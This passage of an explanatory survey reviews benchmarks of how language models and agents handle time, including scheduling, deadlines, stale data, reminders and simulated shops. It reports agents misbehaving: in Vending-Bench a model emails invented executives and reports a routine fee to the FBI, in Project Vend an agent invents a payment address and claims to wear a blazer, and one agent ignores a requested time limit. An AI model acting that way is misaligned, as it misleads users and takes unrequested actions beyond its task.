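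One participant, for example, works from 11:00 to 19:00 Australian Eastern Standard Time, with lunch from 15:00 to 16:00. Suppose she has a three-hour task that she can't start before 14:00 and must do without a break. She can't finish it before lunch, so she starts at 16:00 and ends at 19:00, which is 09:00 Greenwich Mean Time. A colleague in London who needs her result can't start before then.

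| Model | One-day projects | One-week projects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.2% | 14.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1, immediate answer | 10.0% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a chain of thought | 50.3% | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1% | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 86.4% | 81.4% |

Without a chain of thought, none of the ordinary models did better than guessing on the one-week projects. The problems seem sound, since five people with unlimited time got the expected answer to every problem in a sample of 50. Ding and colleagues found that models had particular trouble with time zones and with tasks that run in parallel. That may be why the better models usually found one-day projects harder, since these involve more time zones and clock times. However, a wrong method is also less likely to give the right answer by luck on one-day projects.

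### Rules about the order of states

Researchers also use "temporal" for constraints that involve no clock. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) takes ordinary planning problems and adds rules about which states may occur and in what order. In one problem, an agent in a set of rooms has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions. The added rules are that the green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and the purple box must be in room 3 then or later. With these rules, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

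They tested nine models, including five with reasoning, in five kinds of environment. OpenAI's o3 found the shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one rule, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. These figures exclude longer valid plans, but with ten rules most models usually failed to find any valid plan. The decline may be partly due to plan length, because the problem generator is designed to pick rules that make the shortest plan longer.

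Three failed plans for the red-ball problem illustrate the mistakes. In the first, o3 planned to pick up the purple box without facing it. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to put the box down while facing a door, where there was no room for it. Both are ordinary precondition errors. The third plan, from DeepSeek-R1, broke the rule about the box.

### Downtime, time windows and exclusions

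Jain and Wetter (2025) added constraints one at a time in *R-ConstraintBench* to find out when larger schedules become too hard. The benchmark has 200 levels of ten problems each, and level *k* has *k* precedence constraints. One set of problems has only these constraints. Another adds periods when a resource is unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines for some tasks, and pairs of tasks that mustn't overlap. A further set uses the same kinds of constraint to describe a move between two data centres.

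Every problem has a solution, and any valid schedule counts as correct. The models had one attempt and no tools. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives harder levels more weight, with level 200 counting 200 times as much as level 1.

| Model | Precedence only | Mixed constraints | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.971 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | 0.975 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
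| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.919 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| o4-mini | 0.732 | 0.259 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.071 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that strong models handle precedence well but collapse when the other constraints interact. This is true of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 and o3 did almost as well on the mixed set as on precedence alone. Their scores fell only in the data-centre scenario, where tasks compete for one forklift and one convoy.

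A sample problem from the lowest level of that scenario shows how constraints can interact. Workers have to move two server racks, and the convoy is unavailable from minute 41 to 88 and from 169 to 203.

1. Neither rack can be ready before minute 41, so the convoy can't leave with one until minute 88.
2. Moving rack 1 takes 33 minutes and moving rack 2 takes 58. That makes 91 minutes in total, but the convoy has only 81 minutes before it becomes unavailable again. One rack therefore has to wait until minute 203.
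3. If rack 2 waits, it arrives at minute 261. Installing it takes 41 minutes, so the work ends at minute 302.
4. Rack 2 has to be installed by minute 300, so it must go first.

A model has to use the downtime, the travel times and the deadline together to infer that rack 2 must go first. A schedule that ignores any one of the three can look reasonable and still miss the deadline by two minutes.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that interaction is the main difficulty. Jain and Wetter introduced the three additional kinds of constraint at the same time and never tested each one separately, so one kind may cause most of the difficulty by itself.

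The most common error differed between models. Of GPT-5's invalid schedules, 68% broke a precedence constraint, as did 94% of o3's. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often scheduled two tasks at the same time when they had to be kept apart, which accounted for 48% and 45% of their failures, respectively. Starting too early or finishing too late made up at most 12% of any model's failures. Deadlines may not be easier to meet, though, because a problem can contain up to 200 precedence constraints, which give a model many more chances to break one.

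### The same schedule in different words

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested thirteen models on 1,132 scheduling problems from established operations research collections, which a program had translated into English. The models had to return a complete schedule without using tools. GPT-5.5 did best, producing valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 29.5%. The average across the models was 15.2%.

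| Kind of problem | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that pass through several machines | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| One-week nurse rosters | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| Four-week staff rosters | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| Projects with 12 to 32 tasks and a choice of methods | 56.7% | 49.7% |
| Projects with 32 to 122 tasks and one method each | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| University timetables | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The machine problems and the larger projects have no deadlines, so doing one task at a time in a permitted order always gives a valid but very slow schedule. However, the prompt also instructed the models to finish as early as possible, which means running tasks in parallel. Most invalid schedules for these problems probably occur because the models pack tasks too tightly and lose track of which resources are in use.

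The way projects were described also had a large effect. On the same 100 larger projects, GPT-5.5 gave valid schedules for 82% when the description was plain, but 20% when Sharma and Sharma used themed names, varied the sentences and shuffled the constraints. When they tested these changes separately, shuffling had the clearest effect. With shuffling, the rate at which five of the weaker models broke constraints changed by more than random variation would explain. No single change had much effect on GPT-5.5, so its drop from 82% to 20% remains unexplained.

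Low scores on this test may underestimate some models' ability to schedule. Sharma and Sharma used default settings and told the models to begin their answer with the first line of the schedule, so a model that doesn't reason by default couldn't write a chain of thought first. GPT-5.4's score of 3.7% may therefore be a poor measure of how well it schedules when it can reason before answering.

### Whether models can learn to check deadlines

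An agent can check whether it is already too late to act without building a schedule. Marín (2025) argues in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* that next-token training can't reliably teach even this. He tested eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on eight short scenarios. In one, a team has to respond to a chemical spill within 20 minutes, but the alert went out 25 minutes ago, so it is too late. In another, a stroke patient needs treatment within 30 minutes and symptoms began 25 minutes ago, so there is still time.

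Three models answered every question correctly when Marín used conversational prompts, but their scores fell to 75%, 62.5% and 37.5% when he asked for a strict yes or no. Other models recommended acting even when the deadline had passed. Marín concludes that the models match familiar phrases instead of comparing times, and that reliable deadline checking needs a different architecture.

The experiment is much too small to support that conclusion. With eight scenarios, a single changed answer moves the score by 12.5 percentage points, which can look like a substantial effect. Some of the reported numbers also don't fit the design. Two models reportedly answered "yes" every time and scored 0%, but "yes" is the correct answer in half the scenarios, so they should have scored 50%. The 200-token limit on answers may also have cut off the reasoning of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, whose score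 fell furthest.

Marín's training results also count against his claim. He trained five models further on 200 invented examples, using next-token prediction, and four improved, including Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 25% to 62.5%. Failing when a prompt changes shows that a model is unreliable, but it doesn't show that training couldn't make it reliable.

Larger models can already handle harder deadline problems; GPT-5 scored 0.924 on the mixed constraints. Developers also train such models by rewarding correct answers, so their success doesn't show what next-token training alone can achieve. But it is strong evidence that a model that writes one token at a time can check a deadline. Marín's scenarios state how much time has passed, so they test only whether a model can compare that time with the deadline.

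### Leaving the schedule to a solver

A language model can also describe the scheduling problem formally and let another program find the schedule, as when it translates a problem into PDDL for a classical planner. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches across four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. In the first, the model wrote the schedule itself. In the second, it described the problem in PDDL2.1, which extends PDDL to actions with durations. In the third, it listed the tasks, durations, precedence constraints and resource limits for CP-SAT, a general-purpose constraint solver.

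For the two crates, that list only has to state that

*s*(drive) ≥ *s*(A) + 3,
*s*(drive) ≥ *s*(B) + 2,

and that A and B both need a machine with room for one crate. PDDL2.1 takes more bookkeeping. To make the drive wait for crate A, the model has to define a fact such as "A is packed", make it an effect of packing A and a precondition of driving, and use the same name each time. It also has to list everything that must be done in the goal. If it leaves something out, the solver may return a schedule that skips part of the work.

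The main test had 600 problems with 5 to 100 actions. An answer counted only if the schedule was valid and as short as possible.

| Problems | Model alone | PDDL2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 39% | 5% | 94% |
| 100 actions | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| Kitchen tasks that change partway through | 24% | 1% | 46% |

With five actions, the models scored 96% on their own, so a solver adds little on small problems. With 100 actions and CP-SAT, the four models averaged 83%. Three of them scored above 94%, so GPT-5-mini must have scored below about 50%.

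To find out why PDDL2.1 did so badly, Zhang and colleagues had the models write a neutral list of tasks, durations and dependencies, which an ordinary program then converted to PDDL2.1. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. The models had mostly understood the problems but failed to write consistent PDDL. Even with a perfect list, the PDDL2.1 route reached only 83.9%, compared with 100% for CP-SAT, so its software also caused some failures.

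Writing code for a solver doesn't help every model. In a smaller experiment by Sharma and Sharma, GPT-5.4 gave valid schedules for 39.6% of 470 problems when it wrote a program to find them, up from 8.5% when it answered directly. On the machine problems, it went from solving none to solving all 100. But Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.7% to 14.6% overall, and no model produced a valid university timetable by writing a program.

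Planning is harder when the problem changes during the work. Zhang and colleagues tested this with kitchen problems in which new tasks appear, goals change or equipment becomes unavailable partway through. CP-SAT averaged 98.8% on similar problems without changes, but 46.1% after a change, when the models had to rewrite the whole description. Many of the new descriptions were wrong or in the wrong format.

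Accuracy recovered to 84.5% when the system kept a record of what had already happened. It treated finished tasks as fixed, let running tasks keep their start times, and had the model update only the constraints that the change affected. CP-SAT then rescheduled the rest. In the packing example, suppose the shared machine starts on crate A at 9:00, and at 10:00 the workers learn that crate B will take three hours instead of two. The model changes only B's duration, and CP-SAT keeps A on the machine until 12:00 and moves the truck's departure from 14:00 to 15:00. If the model rewrote the whole description instead, the new schedule might start A again at 10:00.

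This is good evidence that planning depends on state tracking, because both cases used the same solver and the main improvement was in preserving the state. Most of the remaining failures came from problems where the system also had to choose the best way to continue under a changed objective. When the descriptions for CP-SAT were wrong in the larger test, the model had usually misread a duration. As with a wrong goal in PDDL, the solver can't detect this mistake.

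The evidence also comes from fairly simplified problems. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text of the 600 problems from ready-made lists of tasks and was also one of the models tested. The problems with changes are all set in kitchens, and each change arrives as a written message, so the model never has to discover that an oven has failed or a task is running late.

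## Whether models notice time passing while they act

A language model has no internal clock, so an agent depends on timestamps or a clock tool to measure how much time has passed. Counting tokens is a poor substitute, because a model has no information about its own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home graphics card. Nothing in the prompt indicates which of these applies, and some companies offer the same model at several speeds.

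An agent may mishandle time because it lacks information or because it fails to act on information it has. Researchers can tell which by supplying the information and checking whether the error disappears. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, which they could count in the conversation. They did worse when the limit was in clock time, but often improved substantially when shown how much time was left, so much of the failure came from missing information.

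### Deciding whether information is stale

Suppose an agent looks up a share price for a user. If the user asks again five seconds later, the agent can repeat its answer, but if an hour has passed, it should check the price again. If the question is about a published regulation, the agent can repeat its answer even after an hour.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this judgment with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios. The information hardly ever changes in 29 scenarios, changes now and then in 25, as with bookings, and can change within seconds or minutes in 22, as on a stock market. Each conversation has three versions with the same words but a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or use a tool again. The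 researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges clearly agreed.

The score is the average of two percentages: how often the model checks again when people think it should, and how often it answers directly when they think it should. A model that always checks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the three versions of each conversation look identical, so the 18 models had little information to use, and the best scored just above 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, but they did so whether or not people wanted a fresh check.

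In another version of the test, the software calculated the gap and gave it to the model. This brought little further improvement, so subtraction was not the main obstacle. The models seem not to have taken time into account at all. Among six Qwen3 models, at most 3.2% of the chains of thought contained a timestamp and at most 16% contained any word about time. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. They may treat the number of turns as a sign of how much time has passed, which is unreliable because a conversation with many turns can take only two minutes.

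The models are judged against human opinion, and people may disagree about when a second check is worthwhile. Dropping the disputed cases reduces this problem. The models tested, which include OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may exceed the 65% ceiling.

### Estimating how long a task takes

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from printing "hello world" to writing a program that searches for text patterns.

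| Model | Median estimate, relative to real time | Correlation with real time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 times | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 times | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 times | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 times | −0.06 |

The two OpenAI models overestimated task durations by a factor of four to seven, which the paper's summary presents as a result for models in general. The two small open models usually guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant relation to the real durations. GPT-5's guesses did tend to be higher for tasks that took longer.

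The paper also reports that GPT-5 did worse than chance at choosing the longer of two tasks, but this result rests on very little data. GPT-5 chose correctly in two of 11 pairs in which the task that sounds harder finishes sooner. Random guessing would produce a score that low 3.3% of the time. But four models took the test, and if all four were guessing, the chance that at least one would score that low is about 12%. The other three got five or six pairs right.

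The models weren't much better at estimating a task's duration after finishing it than before. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for replies that had taken 8, and 30 seconds for agent tasks that had run for ten minutes.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between tokens and clock time, reached a more favourable conclusion. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies, told them that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 92%, and rose to 93–100% when the prompt gave each reply's token count. They then added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, followed the timestamps and was right 99% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly chose the longer text and was right 16% of the time.

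These results don't contradict Garikaparthi's. Comparing two finished replies only requires knowing that longer texts take longer to write, whereas a model predicting its own running time has to guess how much it will write and know how fast it runs. Wang and colleagues also found that models gave shorter answers to users who said they were in a hurry. This is useful, but the models were responding to words in the prompt, which they could do without any measure of time.

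Agents with a clock can do much better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set time, from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task at three different durations and could check the time at any point.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
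| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

The two GPT models ran in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and Fable ran in Anthropic's, Claude Code. When the researchers swapped the harnesses of Astra and Fable on a smaller set of tasks, most of the gap remained, so the gap comes mainly from the models.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long the user had asked it to take. It adjusted its working time to the request more on open-ended tasks, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. In one run, the user set a limit of 75 seconds. Fable worked for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started timing from that moment, and answered after 15 minutes.

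An agent can also stop on time without spending all of that time on new work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent seemed to finish and then wait, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. For nearly two thirds of tasks, requesting the longest time produced the same score as requesting the shortest. Stopping early is therefore often sensible, and Fable's 4% is a better measure of how closely it follows instructions about time than of whether it can tell the time.

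Hitting a target is also a different skill from forecasting how long a task will take. Before starting, all three agents usually expected to take longer than they did, and Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Estimating the time afterwards was easy if the session record contained times. Sol's estimates of how long it had worked were off by a factor of only 1.07, but by 5.38 when the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues. A tool that reported the elapsed time made the estimates almost exact, so missing information explains nearly all of the error in this case.

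### Updating plans after a break

On 1 March, a user tells an assistant about a medical check-up on 6 May. The assistant keeps notes on how to prepare and on the user's plan to rest that night and continue the next day. On 5 June, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to spend the evening.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave this case to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model checked the clock and wrote in its chain of thought that the appointment was a month in the past. It then advised the user to write down the details of the appointment on 6 May, check the paperwork, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

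The researchers tested five models on up to 19 kinds of event, including visa interviews and driving tests, 30 and 120 days after the event. They varied how the models received the date. The table shows how many replies treated the past event as still to come.

| Model | Clock available as a tool | Date in the user's message | Clock reading already in the context | Note that the event has passed |
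|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

qwen3-vl-plus failed because it lacked the date. It never called the clock after the event had passed, but it almost always gave good advice on this point when the message included the date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 usually called the clock but still often failed when they had the date, even though both had answered every question correctly in a separate test of simple date arithmetic.

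Four of the models show their chains of thought. The researchers examined 346 replies from these models in which the model had the date. In 342 of them, the chain of thought included the fact that the event was over, yet 116 of those 342 replies still included advice to prepare for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of the 116. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made this mistake, so language models can avoid it.

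In 123 matched cases, adding a note that gave both dates and stated that the event had passed cut errors from 73 to zero. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' main difficulty is working out how the dates relate, but that is unlikely because nearly all the chains of thought in their data had already reached the right conclusion. The note may have worked because it presented the conclusion as a fact about the situation, which the model gave more weight than a passing remark in its own reasoning, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

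A longer break didn't help the models avoid the mistake. When the context already contained a clock reading, they treated the event as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of the same 93 after 120 days.

The note also left a second problem. Nothing in the conversation shows whether the user went to the check-up, so after 6 May a model should treat the outcome as unknown. But 102 of 189 replies contained words associated with having completed the check-up. The researchers counted these words automatically, and some of the replies were hedged, so fewer than 102 were real mistakes. Still, an agent has to track when the passage of time makes a state uncertain, as well as when it changes one.

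All the conversations were artificial and in Chinese. The saved plan was to rest "tonight", so a user's question about tonight could prompt the model to repeat it. When the researchers ran 48 cases several times, the verdict changed between runs in 13 of them, so the figures for single models are approximate.

### Acting at the right later moment

Bratman's traveller has to notice that it is six o'clock before he can take his cab. This requires what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something when the right time or event comes, while busy with something else.

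*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test for people into a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent picks an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee or making toast, and decides whether any postponed task is due. The 81 scored tasks include taking asthma medication at 21:00 and booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some tasks change or disappear during the week. The agent sees a clock, email and other sources only if it asks for them.

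The score, F1, penalises both forgetting a task and doing it at the wrong time:

F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + false alarms + missed tasks).

Eight models tried the week with several kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Average F1 | False alarms, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
| A to-do list that the agent updates | 62.8% | 134 |
| Reminders that the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
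| A reminder every 60 simulated minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| A reminder every 30 simulated minutes | 57.8% | 489 |
| A coordinator with three specialist agents | 45.2% | 273 |

The reminders only prompt the agent to consider checking its sources. The paper's summary gives 65.1% as the score of an agent based on GPT-5.4, but 65.1% is the average of the eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with them.

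The ranking is also fragile, because each model went through the same week only once with each kind of help. Optional reminders raised the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the to-do list averages slightly more than optional reminders, at 65.0% against 64.1%.

Checking more often didn't solve the problem. With a reminder every 30 minutes, the models carried out 60.4% of the tasks that required the clock, compared with 54.7% with optional reminders, but they also did many more things at the wrong moment. The specialist agents consulted the sources 1,661 times, more than eight times as often as any single-agent setup, but had a lower average score than every single-agent setup. An agent that checks the clock more often still has to know what each reading means for its pending tasks.

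A better record of those tasks helps more. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each intention separately, with the condition for acting on it and the messages it came from. If a user wants to share slides once they are approved, a discussion about revising the slides should make the system retrieve the intention but not act on it. At each step, the system prompts the model to decide whether to act, find out more or wait, and it deletes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it.

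On PM-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 from 52% to 76%, and the model carried out 57 of the 81 tasks instead of 35. The best competing memory system reached 73%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on this design.

Agents can also fail to act on something they remember. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TriggerBench* with 1,265 tasks in which the user mentions a fact early on and later writes something that should prompt a warning. For example, the user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi and later writes, "I've arrived." GPT-4o answered direct questions about such facts correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But it gave the warning unasked in over 90% of cases in very short conversations and under 40% in the longest.

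Reasoning helps a model give the warning, but can also make it warn too often. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 94.9% of the warnings that were due. When the user had already dealt with the problem, it withheld the warning only 43.9% of the time. None of these cases involved a deadline or an appointment, so they don't show how often the model would give false alarms about time.

On the tasks that did involve time, GPT-4.1 gave 58.7% of the reminders when the user had only mentioned a time, but 81.1% when the user had also asked for a reminder. In conversations extended to 40,000 tokens, these figures fell to 25.9% and 58.0%. Users can therefore avoid many failures by explicitly asking for a reminder.

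An agent that schedules an action in advance doesn't need to remember to do it, but it still has to check the result. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in a simulated home, where they might have to run a device for a certain time and then check its effect on the room. Agents in Codex and Claude Code often submitted a schedule, but the devices were not in the required state at a later check, or the room had not reached its target by the deadline.

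### What prompts, training and time signals can repair

A clock gives an agent the missing information if the agent consults it, but getting a model to use the time is harder. Cheng and colleagues first added a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time, which had almost no effect. Their longer prompt, with example rules for when to check again, clearly helped o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

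Training worked much better. The researchers trained several open models with up to 8 billion parameters to prefer people's choices in about two thirds of the test cases, and the models improved greatly on scenarios left out of training. This suggests that "temporal blindness" is largely a habit that ordinary training fails to correct. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko similarly suspect that rewarding agents for keeping to a requested duration would improve their control over time, but they haven't tested this.

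Another approach feeds the time into the model without writing it in the text. *ChronoState* converts the number of seconds since some event into a list of features and uses them to adjust the activations inside a small Qwen model. If *h* is an activation, the adjusted value is

*h′* = *h* + *α*(*γh* + *β*),

where *γ* and *β* depend on the elapsed time and *α* controls how strongly the signal acts. Training starts with *α* = 0, so the model at first behaves as if nothing had been added. It then learns to choose actions such as refreshing stored data or waiting for a job to finish.

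| Time signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct time, outside the text | 93.1% |
| No time | 55.1% |
| Time taken from another example | 33.2% |
| Timestamp in the text, with training | 98.9% |

The third row shows that the model uses the signal, since a wrong time leads it to wrong actions. But a written timestamp works better if the model also receives training, so the hidden signal's advantage may be security. It comes directly from the system, while text from an untrusted source could contradict a written timestamp. The method also transferred poorly, with only 50.7% accuracy on usage quotas, which were left out of training. The model also doesn't measure time itself, because an outside clock supplies the number.

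For simple checks, such as whether stored data has expired, *ChronoState* recommends ordinary code. Such code could also produce the note that eliminated the outdated advice, since any program can compare 6 May with 5 June. But the program needs instructions on which dates to compare. The developer of an appointment assistant can provide these in advance. An agent organising a conference, however, will find deadlines in emails, contracts and booking pages that nobody listed beforehand, so the model has to recognise that they matter before any program can track them.

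## Agents observed over long runs

Running a small shop takes no advanced reasoning, but the owner has to keep track of orders, stock and dates for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether language models can do this by putting them in charge of a simulated vending machine.

### A vending machine that closed

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks up products with a search tool, orders them from wholesalers by email and sets the prices. It instructs a second agent to do physical work, such as moving goods from the storeroom to the machine. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes to 5 hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day. Goods arrive in the storeroom a few days after the agent orders them, and the agent receives an email when they do.

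The harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the final net worth, including unsold stock.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
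| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are history. The failures are still worth following in detail, because most of them began with the same small mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days:

1. The model ordered goods and expected them on a certain date.
2. It treated them as delivered before they had arrived. In the simulation, goods due on a given day may come in the afternoon, while the agent starts work in the morning.
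3. It told the second agent to restock the machine, which failed because the storeroom didn't contain the goods.
4. It took this for a system failure. It also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the run, so it wrote urgent emails to executives who didn't exist and announced that the business had closed.
5. The simulation went on charging $2 a day. The model reported this to the FBI as theft and answered every further prompt by repeating that the business was dead.

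Sonnet started each of its five runs with $500 and finished with at least $476, so the business it closed had lost at most $24. Checking the storeroom again later that day would have solved the problem.

The original mistake concerns both time and state. An expected delivery date makes it likely that the goods have arrived, but the agent still has to check. Once the model had the wrong state, it explained each new event to fit that state. The worst o3-mini run also began with goods that were still on their way. That model later spent about 1,300 messages writing its tool requests as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't run. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same kind of mistake and stopped working for hundreds of messages, but recovered when it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It then tried again and made some sales.

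Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context can't be the only reason models stop selling. They compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token context window filled up with the day on which it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window filled up on day 51 and it stopped selling on day 102. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, these were days 111 and 25. Agents with a larger memory also did worse than those with a smaller one.

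This doesn't rule out forgetting, because a correlation of 0.167 from only nine averages is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. Once the memory is full, each new message replaces an old one, so a model that forgets an order would tend to fail after that point. Seven of the nine models did stop selling, on average, after their memory had filled. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its notes but never read them. Still, forgetting a message can't explain why a model treats a delivery date as proof of delivery.

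### Later shops, simulated and real

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, an undated page by the research institute Epoch AI, even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

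*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a larger business. The agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, universities, homes, offices and commercial sites for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, goods expire 30 or 90 days after they arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Every day, the agent receives a report on its cash, stock and pending orders. It can also look up the stock of each product and keep a notebook.

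Shi and colleagues ran each model three times and compared it with a fairly simple program. The program sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, subtracts what is in stock or on order, and allows for delivery time.

| Who ran the machines | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 3,950 |
| Simple program | 211 | 65% | 1,624 |
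| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 517 |

All 15 runs made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in every run. The program keeps perfect records, but poor tracking probably explains only part of the other models' lower profits, since all five models also chose a less profitable mix of products than the program did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing but left machines completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while the warehouse held suitable goods.

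Some mistakes were clearly failures to track the state of the warehouse. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 sent 49 restocking instructions for seven machines. The model had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but there weren't enough of the particular products it requested, so the software rejected all 49. In another run, the same model ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. By the last order, the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one product that hadn't sold in that period, and the model bought 80 more.

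GLM-5.3-Flash could correct its understanding of the warehouse stock after an error message, but it repeated the same mistake five days later. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. After the software rejected the instructions, the model sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it sent the same four impossible instructions and made the same correction.

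Shi and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and don't report how common they are. When Kimi K3's instructions failed while an order was on its way, the model ended the day and waited for the delivery. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had closed its business in a similar situation. The better outcome isn't necessarily due to a better model, because AutoVend's daily report shows what is in transit, which may have made waiting the obvious choice.

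Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents choose the stock, the prices and the suppliers, and people refill the machines for a fee.

In Project Vend, Anthropic's model ran a shop for the company's employees. AI policy researcher Helen Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the agent sometimes told customers to send payments to an address it had invented, so it couldn't receive the money. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These mistakes were about facts the agent could have checked or about what it is, and none of them depended on a date or a delay.

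### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, uses a different kind of long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

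1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate if it has no reliable times.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results.
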